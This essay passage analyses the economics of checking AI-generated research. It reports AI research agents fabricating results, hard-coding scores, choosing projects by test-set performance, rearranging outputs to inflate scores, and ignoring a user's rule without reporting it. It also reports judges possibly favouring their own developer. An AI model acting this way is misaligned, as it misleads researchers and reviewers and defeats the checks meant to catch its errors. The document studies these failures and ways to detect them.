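He and colleagues found no matching rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed or had to fix. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing caught little, or the automated reviewers caught the same problems. But developers reverse or fix a change only after somebody notices a problem. Users complain when software breaks, whereas a wrong number in a research paper can go years without causing any visible failure. The finding is therefore mildly reassuring for software companies and much less so for research.

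AI research shows a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found traces of AI authorship in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

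When developers use AI to write more code, the amount of finished software grows by a smaller proportion. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 developers with similar developers a year earlier. Those who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The number of new apps in the main app stores also grew, but people's total use of new apps did not.

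Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still do, including review. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.25. That is a low value, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple), the output of a stage is

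output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is what AI helped to produce and *H* is human effort. Raising *A* by 180% while *H* stays the same increases output by only 24%. Raising *A* without limit increases it by 26%. In a pipeline with these properties, almost any money spent on producing more unchecked work would be wasted, and extra human effort or a cheaper way to check would be worth a great deal.

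The 0.25 estimate shouldn't be applied to research, because it comes from software and the human steps include deciding what to release as well as checking for errors. But the same kind of bottleneck would explain why 166 papers in 17 days did not add 166 usable new results to machine learning.

Automating the review has not clearly reduced the burden on people so far. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up.

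### When the producer doesn't pay for the check

The company in He and colleagues' study at least paid for both the code and the reviews. In scientific publishing, one person produces the paper and somebody else checks it. An author who cares only about getting published will submit whenever

P(acceptance) × value of acceptance > cost of producing the paper

and the reviewers' time does not appear in this inequality at all. Suppose an accepted paper is worth $5,000 to its author. If the paper costs $1,120 to produce, submitting it pays when the chance of acceptance is above 22%. If it costs $15, a chance of one in 333 is enough. At $365 per check, other people would then do about $122,000 worth of checking for every accepted paper. Editors can reject many bad papers faster than that, so the real figure would be lower, but the author has no reason to care either way.

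Producing a paper used to take months, which discouraged people from submitting work with little chance of success. Faster production removes that deterrent even if the average paper gets no worse.

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, met this problem early. They paid rewards for reports of security flaws, and language models wrote many of the reports they received, which were fluent and technical but false. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of that year's reports had been genuine. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, which adds up to at least about 30 hours of work for every real flaw. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, which reduced what people could gain from a genuine report without adding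 a fee or penalty for a false one.

Since October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review, has limited each submitter to two papers a month. It describes the rule as a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers. Under the cap, one person would need almost seven years to post the FARS papers. But the cap doesn't limit how many people submit, and *Times Higher Education* reported that total submissions rose to 42,152 in October.

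H. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, argued in a July 2026 editorial, *AI in scientific publishing*, that AI is making scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive because publishers need more human effort to check AI-generated papers rigorously. But in *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, he writes that AI can help journals catch altered images and make sure that authors have posted their data.

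On the Chinese news site Huxiu, Zhao Bin of Fudan University (2026) replied to Thorp's editorial. He argues that Thorp treats early problems as permanent and counts the extra checking but not the labour AI saves elsewhere, for example in drug research. He also blames the pressure to publish, which rewarded bad papers long before language models existed, and points out that leading journals were already slow and expensive.

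The objection about savings is right that extra checking work doesn't show that science as a whole is losing. But it doesn't address Thorp's complaint, because the author who saves a month and the reviewer who loses a day are different people. AI could be a net benefit to science and still leave journals unable to cope, since the time authors save doesn't go to reviewers.

Some editors leave the work of checking AI-generated papers to reviewers. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes three requests in two months to review papers that seemed to be largely AI-generated, with missing or incomplete disclosures. Each time, he told the editors, who said they would do nothing beyond letting him mention it in a critical review. Screening out everything that involved AI would not be a good solution. Bresnahan (2026), in *LLMs and the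 work of science*, argues that the use of a language model is a very weak indicator of whether research is good, so somebody still has to look at the evidence.

AI-generated criticism can take as much work to check as AI-generated research. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, describes an anonymous audit in which two AI agents tried to replicate papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and a third agent checked the results. The audit reported problems, and a popular economics blog publicised it, but its creator had released neither data nor code. Anyone who wanted to check the accusations would have had to redo the work, and the economists had to respond to them anyway.

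When the producer also has to do the checking, they can stop producing if the checking becomes too much work. In *Science at LLM Speed*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes building an autonomous research loop to study improvisation in recordings of live music. Its detector failed on 44 recordings that had not been used during development. For a second attempt, Meiklejohn wrote rules that forbade dividing the music into fixed 90-second blocks. The agent's code did so anyway, and the loop never reported the contradiction. Meiklejohn concluded that a system needing this much supervision was only "generating work for a human auditor", deleted both sets of results and abandoned the study. If the same results had gone to a journal, the work of finding the errors would have fallen to reviewers, who could not have switched off the loop.

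## Using AI to check AI

A language model can read a paper along with its code and logs far faster than a person. The AI judge in *Into the Unknown* took about 28 minutes per submission. If AI checks were also accurate, they would largely end the shortage of human checkers. They have nearly done so for some errors, such as invented references. For other kinds of error, AI checkers miss a large share or raise so many false alarms that people have to redo the checks.

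### Reviewers that read only the paper

The AI reviewers at the Agents4Science conference worked almost entirely from the text of each paper. Chen and colleagues compared the reviews with the 1,027 fabrications FabScore had found in 38 of the submissions. A Claude model counted a fabrication as caught if a review had raised a concern about that claim. The reviewers caught 142, or 13.8%.

The reviewers caught about half of the 27 cases of fabricated data, about a third of the 117 fabricated results, and only 10% of the 883 cases where the code did not run the experiment that the paper described. A reader may recognise that a dataset doesn't exist or that two tables are inconsistent, but a hard-coded success rate looks like any other number on the page. Among the 49 reviews that caught something, 63% did so through a contradiction within the paper, and only two pointed to a mismatch between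 the paper and its code.

The 13.8% is a share of claims, and these papers averaged 27 fabrications each. A reviewer who overlooks one script can miss dozens of fabrications, so the share of bad papers in which a reviewer noticed at least one problem may well be higher.

### What logs and code add

Some flaws leave no trace in the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether The AI Scientist-v2 chooses its results by looking at the test data, which researchers are supposed to hold back for one final measurement. They had the system pick one project from each set of five finished candidates. When the training, validation and test results ranked the candidates in the same order, it never picked the worst. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The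 system picked that candidate in 49% of 200 trials. A paper about that project would report a real test score and could leave out the other four candidates.

Luo and colleagues then measured how much better a checker does when it sees more than the paper. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 AI-generated projects, half of them with the flaw. When a flaw was too rare, they inserted it by hand and edited the logs to match. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

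| Flaw | Caught (paper only) | False alarms (paper only) | Caught (with logs and code) | False alarms (with logs and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test result | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

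Given only the paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as chance. Adding the logs and code raised that to 74.0%. A stronger model would probably do better with the full record, but if the evidence isn't in the paper, no model can find it there. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

Even with the full record, this checker raised too many false alarms for anyone to act on its results alone. If one project in ten had a particular flaw, only about 22% of the alarms for that flaw would be correct. If the four checks err independently, the checker would also raise at least one false alarm on about three quarters of the projects that had none of the four flaws.

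### When checkers share blind spots

An obvious remedy for an unreliable checker is to add another, but the gain depends on how far their blind spots overlap. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors together miss 4% if their misses are independent, and still 20% if their blind spots are identical. For cases in between,

P(both miss) = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is each checker's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* at 20% and *ρ* at 0.5, the pair misses 12%. More copies may not help much. If every copy of a model is blind to the same 10% of errors, a hundred copies will still miss that 10%.

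An AI checker is less effective if it shares blind spots with the author. Suppose a model reviews its own draft and fixes every error it recognises. The remaining errors are the ones it doesn't recognise, so a second copy of the model could miss almost all of them, even if it catches 80% of ordinary errors.

Different models share errors too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more strongly correlated, so the problem may grow as models improve.

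Song's experiment used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with five planted errors in each. A new Claude session that saw only the finished work found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second new Claude session brought the total to 64, whereas adding a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 brought it to 85.

The benefit of mixing models may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one, since GPT-5.4 was the better of the two, with 64 errors found on its own. On the 29 pieces where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two models also missed many of the same errors. Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses were independent, about 54 errors would have been missed by both, but the actual number was 65.

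A different model does not help if it is much weaker. Gemini 2.5 Flash found an average of 20% to 24% of the planted errors per review, compared with 27% for a new Claude session. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation was also a poor use of money. Claude found 23% of the errors that way, and a larger share of its complaints matched no planted error. These figures are rough, because software matched the complaints to the errors and Song could not confirm that the stored Claude reviews were the model's unedited output.

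*VeriLoop* describes a case in which a model caught its own mistake, contrary to the idea that models can't. Claude Haiku, a small model, had written an analysis script that divided the errors in each segment of the data by the size of the whole dataset. The script ran normally, but every error measure it reported was wrong. As a reviewer, Haiku caught the bug in all six attempts, while Claude Sonnet, a larger model from the same family, missed it in all six. Someone relying on Sonnet's unanimous reviews would have approved the paper.

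The same test included 16 research projects, seven of them defective. OpenAI's Codex judged all 16 correctly in each of three attempts, the best result for any AI checker in this section. However, seven defects are too few to establish a catch rate, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate extends down to 65%. The VeriLoop team relabelled one project from defective to clean after an audit, and Codex's verdict on it would have counted as a miss under the original label. Five of the seven defects were planted, and every model caught all five, which again suggests that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones.

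Two judges can also apply different standards. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 *Into the Unknown* submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, it passed twice as many as the official judge, GPT-6-Astra. Claude passed seven submissions that GPT-6-Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6-Astra had passed. On the few submissions that Claude graded more than once, it almost always reached the same verdicts on individual conditions, as did GPT-6-Astra. Rerunning either judge would therefore have revealed little of the disagreement.

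A judge may also favour models from its own developer. Claude marked a smaller share of the integrity conditions as failed than GPT-6-Astra did for every group of agents. The gap was widest for Anthropic's agents, at 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for OpenAI's. There were only 30 submissions, so chance could explain why the gap varied between groups. The judges also ran in different software, which may have affected their verdicts.

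Disagreement between the judges is still useful, because a person can review the eight submissions they disagree on instead of all 30. But their agreement on the other 22 is a reason to trust those verdicts only if the judges rarely make the same errors, and Song's data suggest that shared errors aren't rare.

### Checks without a model's judgment

Ordinary software doesn't share a language model's blind spots and costs almost nothing to run, so VeriLoop applies its fixed rules for scripts and reported numbers before giving the project to any model. On the 16 test projects, these rules stopped five of the seven defective ones, one of them by accident, and wrongly stopped two of the nine clean ones. They missed Haiku's division bug and a conclusion that went beyond the results, because neither broke a rule about the form of the code or the source of a number.

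The developers could see these 16 projects while they finished the rules, so *VeriLoop* also tested the rules on 21 new tasks. The agent completed 18 tasks and made none of the errors that the tasks were designed to provoke, so this test could not measure the catch rate. The rules wrongly flagged two of 289 numbers. One was the midpoint between two logged values, and the other came from the input data, which the rules did not search.

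The claim-to-evidence checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues addresses the harder problem of misattributed numbers. For each number in a paper, it works as follows:

1. It finds every value in the agent's result files that rounds to the number.
2. It compares the words near the number in the paper (*C*) with the words in the stored value's label and file name (*E*), using the score |*C* ∩ *E*| ÷ √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|). The score is high when the two sets of words largely overlap.
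3. It repeats the search for up to ten slightly different decoy values, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for a reported 0.4583.
4. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

For example, one paper gives the half-chain entropy of a system as 0.8749. The checker certifies that number because a results file contains 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match is a training setting, so the checker doesn't certify it.

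Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the checker's verdicts with hand labels for 211 results. It certified 85, and people agreed with 78 of those (92%). But it certifies only about 23% of all results, after correcting for how the team chose its sample. People could trace 80 of the 126 results it left uncertified, so an uncertified number is more likely to be sound than not. The checker often failed to certify these 80 because another entry, such as an unrelated log line, matched better than the right one, or because the sentence contained so many numbers that the match was weak.

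A language model has the opposite weakness. Given the closest matches the checker had found, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the numbers people could trace, but also 19 of the 53 they couldn't, compared with seven for the checker.

Suppose a paper has 100 results and 70 of them are properly supported, roughly the share in the team's held-out sample. At these rates, Claude would accept about 77 results and leave 23 for a person to check. About 11 of the accepted results would be unsupported, which is over a third of the 30 unsupported results in the paper. The checker, which is cheap to run, would certify about 25 results, with one or two mistakes, and leave 75 for a person.

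Combining the checker with Claude helps. On 129 results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were correct. Of the 35 unsupported numbers in that set, the checker accepted six and Claude accepted 11. Both accepted one of the same numbers, compared with about two expected if their errors were independent. These counts are too small to prove independence, but the overlap compares well with that of Song's pair of language models. It may be better to pair a language model with a checker that works differently than with another language model.

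The checker's results also raised doubts about Claude Opus 5.5, which the official judge had rated highly. In the submissions it could process, the checker certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers but only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's, about the same as for much weaker agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest this may be because the judge applied only two or three traceability conditions per submission, so it mainly checked headline numbers, which Claude Opus 5.5 usually reported correctly. They haven't labelled enough of that agent's numbers to test this hypothesis.

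### Recording evidence while writing

Much of this checking is necessary only because the agent did not record where its numbers came from. *ScientistOne* proposes a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim must link to a recorded source, and describes a research system that builds these links as it works.

The system's writing agent starts with a draft in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, a score, a reference or an ablation result. Software confirms that each tagged item exists and that the main score matches the recorded one. A language model checks for contradictions and exaggeration, and the agent revises the draft. Once the full paper is written, a verifier compares each claim with its source again, because rephrasing a claim can change its meaning.

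In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims matched the log line that the writing agent had named, and most of the 12 failures were mistakes in picking out the numbers. But numbers counted as matching if they were within 5% of each other, so a paper could report 90% accuracy when the log recorded 86%.

The team also audited 75 papers, 15 each from ScientistOne and four other systems: AI-Researcher, DeepScientist, AutoResearchClaw and The AI Scientist-v2. All five used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same five problems in computer systems. The audit reran the code to see whether it gave the reported score, and looked up every reference. Language models then voted on whether the code broke the rules of the task and whether it matched the method section.

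| System | Score reproduced | Broke task rules | Nonexistent references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

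The same Google researchers built ScientistOne, designed the audit and adapted the other systems to the tasks, so the comparison needs to be repeated independently. They had to rewrite much of The AI Scientist-v2's instructions, and they advise against comparing it with the others on how well it follows task rules or how well its papers match its code. The reference results are the most convincing because anyone can look up whether a paper exists. ScientistOne and The AI Scientist-v2 take references from database searches, and none of their references were fake. In the two systems that relied on the model's memory, 9% and 21% were fake.

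Some results in the other columns are less clear than they look. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs depended on helper files that were missing when the team ran them separately, so a score that failed to reproduce wasn't necessarily invented. A DeepScientist program rearranged table columns to inflate its score, much like the one AI-Researcher program that counted as breaking the rules, but it does not appear in the table because only two of five votes flagged it.

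Rerunning the code exposed errors that a search of the logs would have missed. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, but its submitted code scored 22.79. The higher score appeared in the system's files, but it came from an ablation run that used different code.

ScientistOne's verifier also made a mistake. It passed a paper that described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. People misattribute results too. In *Science One Framework*, Google's summary of the project, Meng and Pfister (2026) use the same phrase as an example of competing systems misdescribing their code, although the ScientistOne paper reports it as ScientistOne's own error.

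### Shortening the human check

AI can also save reviewers time without making the decision for them. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that prepares evidence for a reviewer but doesn't recommend whether to accept or reject the paper. It lists the paper's main claims, searches for related work, checks the references and, if there is code, tries to run it. It may fix installation problems, but it may not change the method, data or evaluation. It then labels each claim as supported, partially supported, in conflict with the evidence, or inconclusive, and links each label to the reasons for it.

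In a test with reviewers, the system cut the average review time by 58% and raised the share of major claims that the reviews addressed from 87% to 99%. With that saving, the same people could review about 2.4 times as many papers, enough to absorb a doubling of submissions but not a tenfold increase.

Reviewers can address a claim and still misjudge it, however. Yue and colleagues tested the system on 35 machine-learning papers with 463 major claims, of which only 0.6%, or about three, conflicted with the evidence. That is far too few to show whether reviewers who use the system catch more false claims. This matters because in the AI Replication Games of 2024, teams that could use ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. A test on papers with known errors would show whether reviewers who work faster with the system also become less careful.

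### Traceable is not the same as true

Each check can certify only part of what a reader wants to know.

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of the paper alone | The model saw no problem in the text | Anything that only the code or logs would reveal |
| AI review with code and logs | The model saw no mismatch | Errors that the model doesn't recognise |
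| Looking up references | The cited work exists | It may not support the sentence |
| Tracing a number | The number comes from the stated result | The experiment behind it may be faulty |
| Rerunning the code | The code gives the reported score | The code may measure the wrong thing |

A paper can pass all of these checks and still mislead. When The AI Scientist-v2 picks a project for its high test score, the score is in the log, the code reproduces it, and the method section can describe that code accurately. The score is still likely to be too high because of this selection. Measuring the method on fresh data would correct for that, but it requires a new experiment.

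A paper can document where its numbers came from and still be weak in other ways. When the *ScientistOne* team had an AI reviewer score the papers from its audit, ScientistOne's averaged 2.3 out of 4 for soundness, the highest of the five systems, and the reviewer would have accepted six of the 15. Across all the systems, its most common complaints were that papers didn't compare their methods with published ones and didn't test them in complete, working systems.

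Machine checking therefore removes much of the cost of finding out whether a pipeline reported its work accurately, provided the pipeline keeps good records. It saves much less on finding out whether the work was right, because that still requires paying for new data or for an expert who can tell what the experiment should have measured.

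## Calculating when checking is worth its cost

Checking for errors is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the effort it takes. That depends on how often the pipeline is wrong, how much damage a false claim does, and how well the check separates false claims from true ones. With a number for each, a team can work out whether to use the pipeline's output as it is, check it first, or leave the research to people.

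### The break-even error rate

The calculation needs eight quantities. The last column gives imaginary values for a single claim.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Cost of producing a claim | $1 |
| *v* | Cost of checking it | $10 |
| *p* | Error rate (share of claims that are false) | 10% |
| *G* | Gain from using a true claim | $100 |
| *L* | Loss from accepting a false claim | $400 |
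| *d* | Catch rate (share of false claims that the check detects) | 80% |
| *a* | False-alarm rate (share of true claims that the check rejects) | 5% |
| *h* | Cost of a sound claim made by people | $30 |

If a team uses every claim unchecked, each one is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* − *c* on average, or $49 in the example. Unchecked use therefore pays only if

*p* < (*G* − *c*) ÷ (*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate, here 99 ÷ 500, or 19.8%. It falls quickly as false claims become more harmful:

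| Loss from a false claim | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| $100 | 49.5% |
| $400 | 19.8% |
| $1,000 | 9.0% |
| $10,000 | 1.0% |

The production cost hardly matters once it is small. Cutting it from $1 to nothing raises the break-even rate only from 19.8% to 20%, so cheaper production can't make up for an error rate that is too high.

When production takes almost no resources, a team needs only the ratio of *L*, the loss from a false claim, to *G*, the gain from a true one. The ratio is easier to guess than either amount. At the 21.2% fabrication rate that Chen and colleagues found with FabScore, using claims unchecked is worthwhile if the loss is less than about 3.7 times the gain. At the 0.4% rate they found for FARS, the limit rises to about 250 times. Both limits are too high, because FabScore's rates are lower bounds.

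*G* is an average over all true claims, including useless ones. If half the true claims in the example were worth nothing, *G* would be $50 and the break-even rate would drop to 10.9%. The calculation can also use whole papers instead of claims, as long as every quantity, including the error rate, refers to papers.

### When a check pays

With a check, the team loses some true claims to false alarms and still accepts the false claims that the check misses. The average value becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*G* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c* − *v*. Subtracting the value of unchecked use shows that checking is better if

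*p* · *d* · *L* > *v* + (1 − *p*) · *a* · *G*

A check is worth running when the loss it prevents exceeds its price plus the value of the true claims it wrongly rejects. In the example, the check prevents $32 of losses per claim and costs $14.50, so it adds $17.50. At an error rate of 2%, it would prevent only $6.40 of losses and cost $14.90.

A check can do harm even if running it takes no time or money. With these catch and false-alarm rates, rejecting true claims loses more value than stopping false ones saves whenever the error rate is below about 1.5%. As a pipeline's error rate falls, the team may therefore need to switch off a check that used to be valuable.

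A check can also save a lot of money without making the pipeline worth running. If half the claims in the example are false, checking cuts the loss per claim by $147.50, from $151 to $3.50, but the team would still do better to use none of the claims. Checking raises the break-even error rate from 19.8% to 48%.

False alarms do so much harm here because the team discards every claim that the check rejects. In a hand-labelled sample, the claim-to-evidence checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues left 46 of 53 unsupported numbers uncertified, but also 80 of 158 traceable ones. If 30% of a paper's numbers were unsupported, discarding everything uncertified would be worthwhile only if keeping an unsupported number did at least 1.4 times as much harm as keeping a traceable one did good, even if the checker cost nothing to run.

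The alternative is to send rejected claims to a better check, so that a false alarm leads to a second look rather than the loss of a true claim. On the 16 projects in *VeriLoop*, the free rules wrongly stopped two clean projects, while OpenAI's Codex judged every project correctly. Rejecting whatever either one flagged would have lost those two clean projects and caught no more bad ones than Codex alone. *VeriLoop* recommends rejecting work outright only for violations of its code rules, which raised no false alarms in its tests, and giving warnings about numbers to the model as evidence. That advice rests on few projects, but it agrees with the formula.

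### When automation beats people

Suppose checking is perfect. A pipeline needs 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) attempts on average to get one sound claim, and pays for production and checking each time, so a sound claim costs

(*c* + *v*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Automation is cheaper than people if this cost is below *h*. In the example, it is $12.22, compared with $30 for people. The human figure has to include the cost of human errors and of checking human work, or people will look cheaper than they are.

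Even if production were free, a sound claim would still cost *v* ÷ (1 − *p*). Automation therefore can't compete once *v* exceeds (1 − *p*)*h*, which is $27 in the example, however low the production cost falls.

An AI Scientist paper costs about $15 to produce, and rerunning an economics study costs about $365. At those production and checking costs, if half the papers were sound and the check were perfect, each sound paper would cost $760. Free production would reduce that to $730, halving the share of bad papers would reduce it to $507, and halving the cost of the check would reduce it to $395. A developer who wants cheaper research should therefore work first on the check, then on reliability, and hardly at all on production costs.

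### What a good FARS paper cost

The FARS deployment is one of the few cases with both a production bill and human scores. At the $1,120 per paper that Tang and colleagues reported, and with 16 of the 140 reviewed papers reaching ICLR's mark for acceptance, each paper at the mark cost about $9,800. (The earlier figure of $11,600 also charges the 16 papers with the cost of the 26 that nobody reviewed.)

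That figure depends heavily on papers with only one reviewer. Of the 45 papers with one reviewer, 31% reached the mark, compared with two of the 95 (2.1%) with two or three. Counting only those 95, each paper that reached the mark cost about $53,000.

Both figures exclude the cost of checking because the reviewers were volunteers. The next table adds an assumed price for each of their 282 reviews, 237 of which covered the 95 papers that had more than one review. At $100 an hour, $650 pays for six and a half hours of reviewing.

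| Assumed price per review | Cost per paper at the mark (all 140) | Cost per paper at the mark (two or three reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $9,800 | $53,200 |
| $100 | $11,600 | $65,100 |
| $650 | $21,300 | $130,200 |
| $2,000 | $45,100 | $290,200 |

At $650 per review, free production would still leave a cost of about $77,000 per paper under the stricter standard.

Two successes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 2 of 95 runs from about 0.3% to 7.4%, so producing a paper that meets the stricter standard could cost anywhere from $15,000 to more than $400,000. That standard is also harsher than a conference's, because a single score below 6 failed a paper. Some papers that fail it still have value, such as those with a clear negative result. The $9,800 figure is almost certainly too low for a paper that several experts would accept, but the $53,000 figure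 could be too high or too low.

Since one score below 6 ruled a paper out, the organisers could have saved money by requesting a second review only for papers that passed the first. The same papers would have passed, with an average of about 1.2 reviews per submission instead of 2.5. At $650 per review, this would have cut the cost of each paper that met the mark from $130,000 to about $90,000.

### How good a filter has to be

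A check that misses most errors changes the accepted output very little. The share of accepted claims that are true is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) ÷ [(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) + *p*(1 − *d*)]

In the FabScore audit, 78.8% of claims were true, counting every undecided claim as true. The AI reviewers at Agents4Science caught 13.8% of fabrications. A filter with that catch rate and no false alarms would raise the true share from 78.8% to about 81%. Raising the true share to 95% would take a catch rate of 80%, and raising it to 99% would take 96%.

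The required catch rate also rises as discoveries get harder. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a system that generates candidate results, checks them, stores the ones it accepts and trains on them. Early on, many candidates are new and true. Later, most of the true ones are repeats, while false candidates may be as common as before. To keep the false share of newly accepted results below *f*, the miss rate has to satisfy

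1 − *d* ≤ (1 − *a*) · *M* · *f* ÷ [*U*(1 − *f*)]

where *M* is the chance that a candidate is both new and true, and *U* is the chance that it is false. Suppose *U* is 20%, *a* is 5%, and the team accepts a false share of 5%. While 20% of candidates are new and true, a catch rate of 95% is enough. When only 2% are, the check has to catch 99.5%.

Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. It gets worse if the system trains on what it has accepted, since accepting a false result can make similar ones more likely. Their argument is purely mathematical, and the trap occurs only if the share of false candidates stays high while new discoveries become rare. A generator that makes fewer errors as it learns could avoid it.

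### Where to put the checks

An early check can save the cost of the later steps. Suppose $1,000 of the $1,120 for a FARS paper is spent after planning, one plan in five has a fatal flaw, and an expert would spot 70% of those flaws. Reading the plans would save an average of 0.2 × 0.7 × $1,000, or $140 per project, enough to pay for an hour or so of the expert's time. For a $15 paper, the same check would save at most $2.10 on average, so it makes more sense to let the pipeline finish and check the result.

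When work takes few resources to produce, human checks are therefore usually more worthwhile near the end of a project. Early checks also can't find errors that enter later. But an early check is still worthwhile before a slow or expensive experiment, and a result needs checking before other studies build on it, because *L* grows with every study that does.

If a project has to pass several checks and stops at the first failure, the order affects the bill. Take two checks, *i* and *j*, and a paper that contains an error. Running *i* first costs *vᵢ* + (1 − *dᵢ*)*vⱼ* on average, and running *j* first costs *vⱼ* + (1 − *dⱼ*)*vᵢ*. Comparing the two, *i* should go first if

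*dᵢ* ÷ *vᵢ* > *dⱼ* ÷ *vⱼ*

The check that catches the most errors per dollar goes first. Suppose a program costs $1 and catches 30% of bad papers, while an expert review costs $650 and catches 60%. If papers caught by the first check skip the second, running the program first costs an average of $456 per bad paper, and running it second costs about $650. The order doesn't change the cost of checking a good paper that passes both.

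The survey *Sequential testing problem* (2025) gives a general rule for a system that works only if all its parts work, which is to first test the parts with the lowest ratio of cost to chance of failure. For research checks, the chance of failure includes false alarms. A check with many false alarms can therefore come early in this order, so a team should first decide whether the check is worth having.

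*Autonomous Research Pipelines* (2026), an anonymous paper written partly by the AI system it describes, applies the ordering rule to a 12-agent pipeline for finance theory. The example shows how easily the rule can go wrong. The 62% catch rate listed for the idea reviewer is only the share of ideas it rejected, and nobody knows how many of those ideas were bad. The paper's ratios would also put the agent that scores whole theories (0.90) before the one that audits the mathematics (0.72), but the paper calls the opposite order correct.

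The paper also estimates that about 4.3 checks would be best, although the inputs it states can't give more than 3.7. The underlying idea is sound, because each additional check has fewer errors left to find. Suppose 20% of claims are false, each false claim costs $400, and each check costs $5 and independently catches 70% of the remaining errors. The first check then prevents $56 of losses per claim, the second $17, the third just over $5 and the fourth $1.50. The first three checks are therefore worth their cost, the third only barely, and fewer would be if the checks tend to miss the same errors.

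*Autonomous Research Pipelines* proposes stopping automatic revision and asking a person when another automatic round is worth less than a human review, after subtracting the cost of each. In one run, the pipeline spent almost four hours on its first problem while its own scorer kept rating the theories between 53 and 60 out of 100. It then switched to another problem and reached a score of 63 in 72 minutes. The flat scores were a sign to stop earlier, although the scorer's ratings are weak evidence that the second theory was any better.

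### Checking every claim or a sample

If a share *p* of claims is false, a random sample of *n* claims contains no false ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 randomly chosen claims are all true, a team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 claims with no errors. A single error among 300 raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

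The rule requires independent samples, but errors in AI-written papers cluster. Suppose a pipeline fabricates every claim in 5% of its papers and none in the rest. A team that samples one claim from each of 300 papers will almost certainly find a fabrication, but if it takes all 300 claims from seven papers, it has a 70% chance of finding none. The team also needs to check the claims carefully, because if it misses half of all errors, it must sample 600 claims to establish the same bound.

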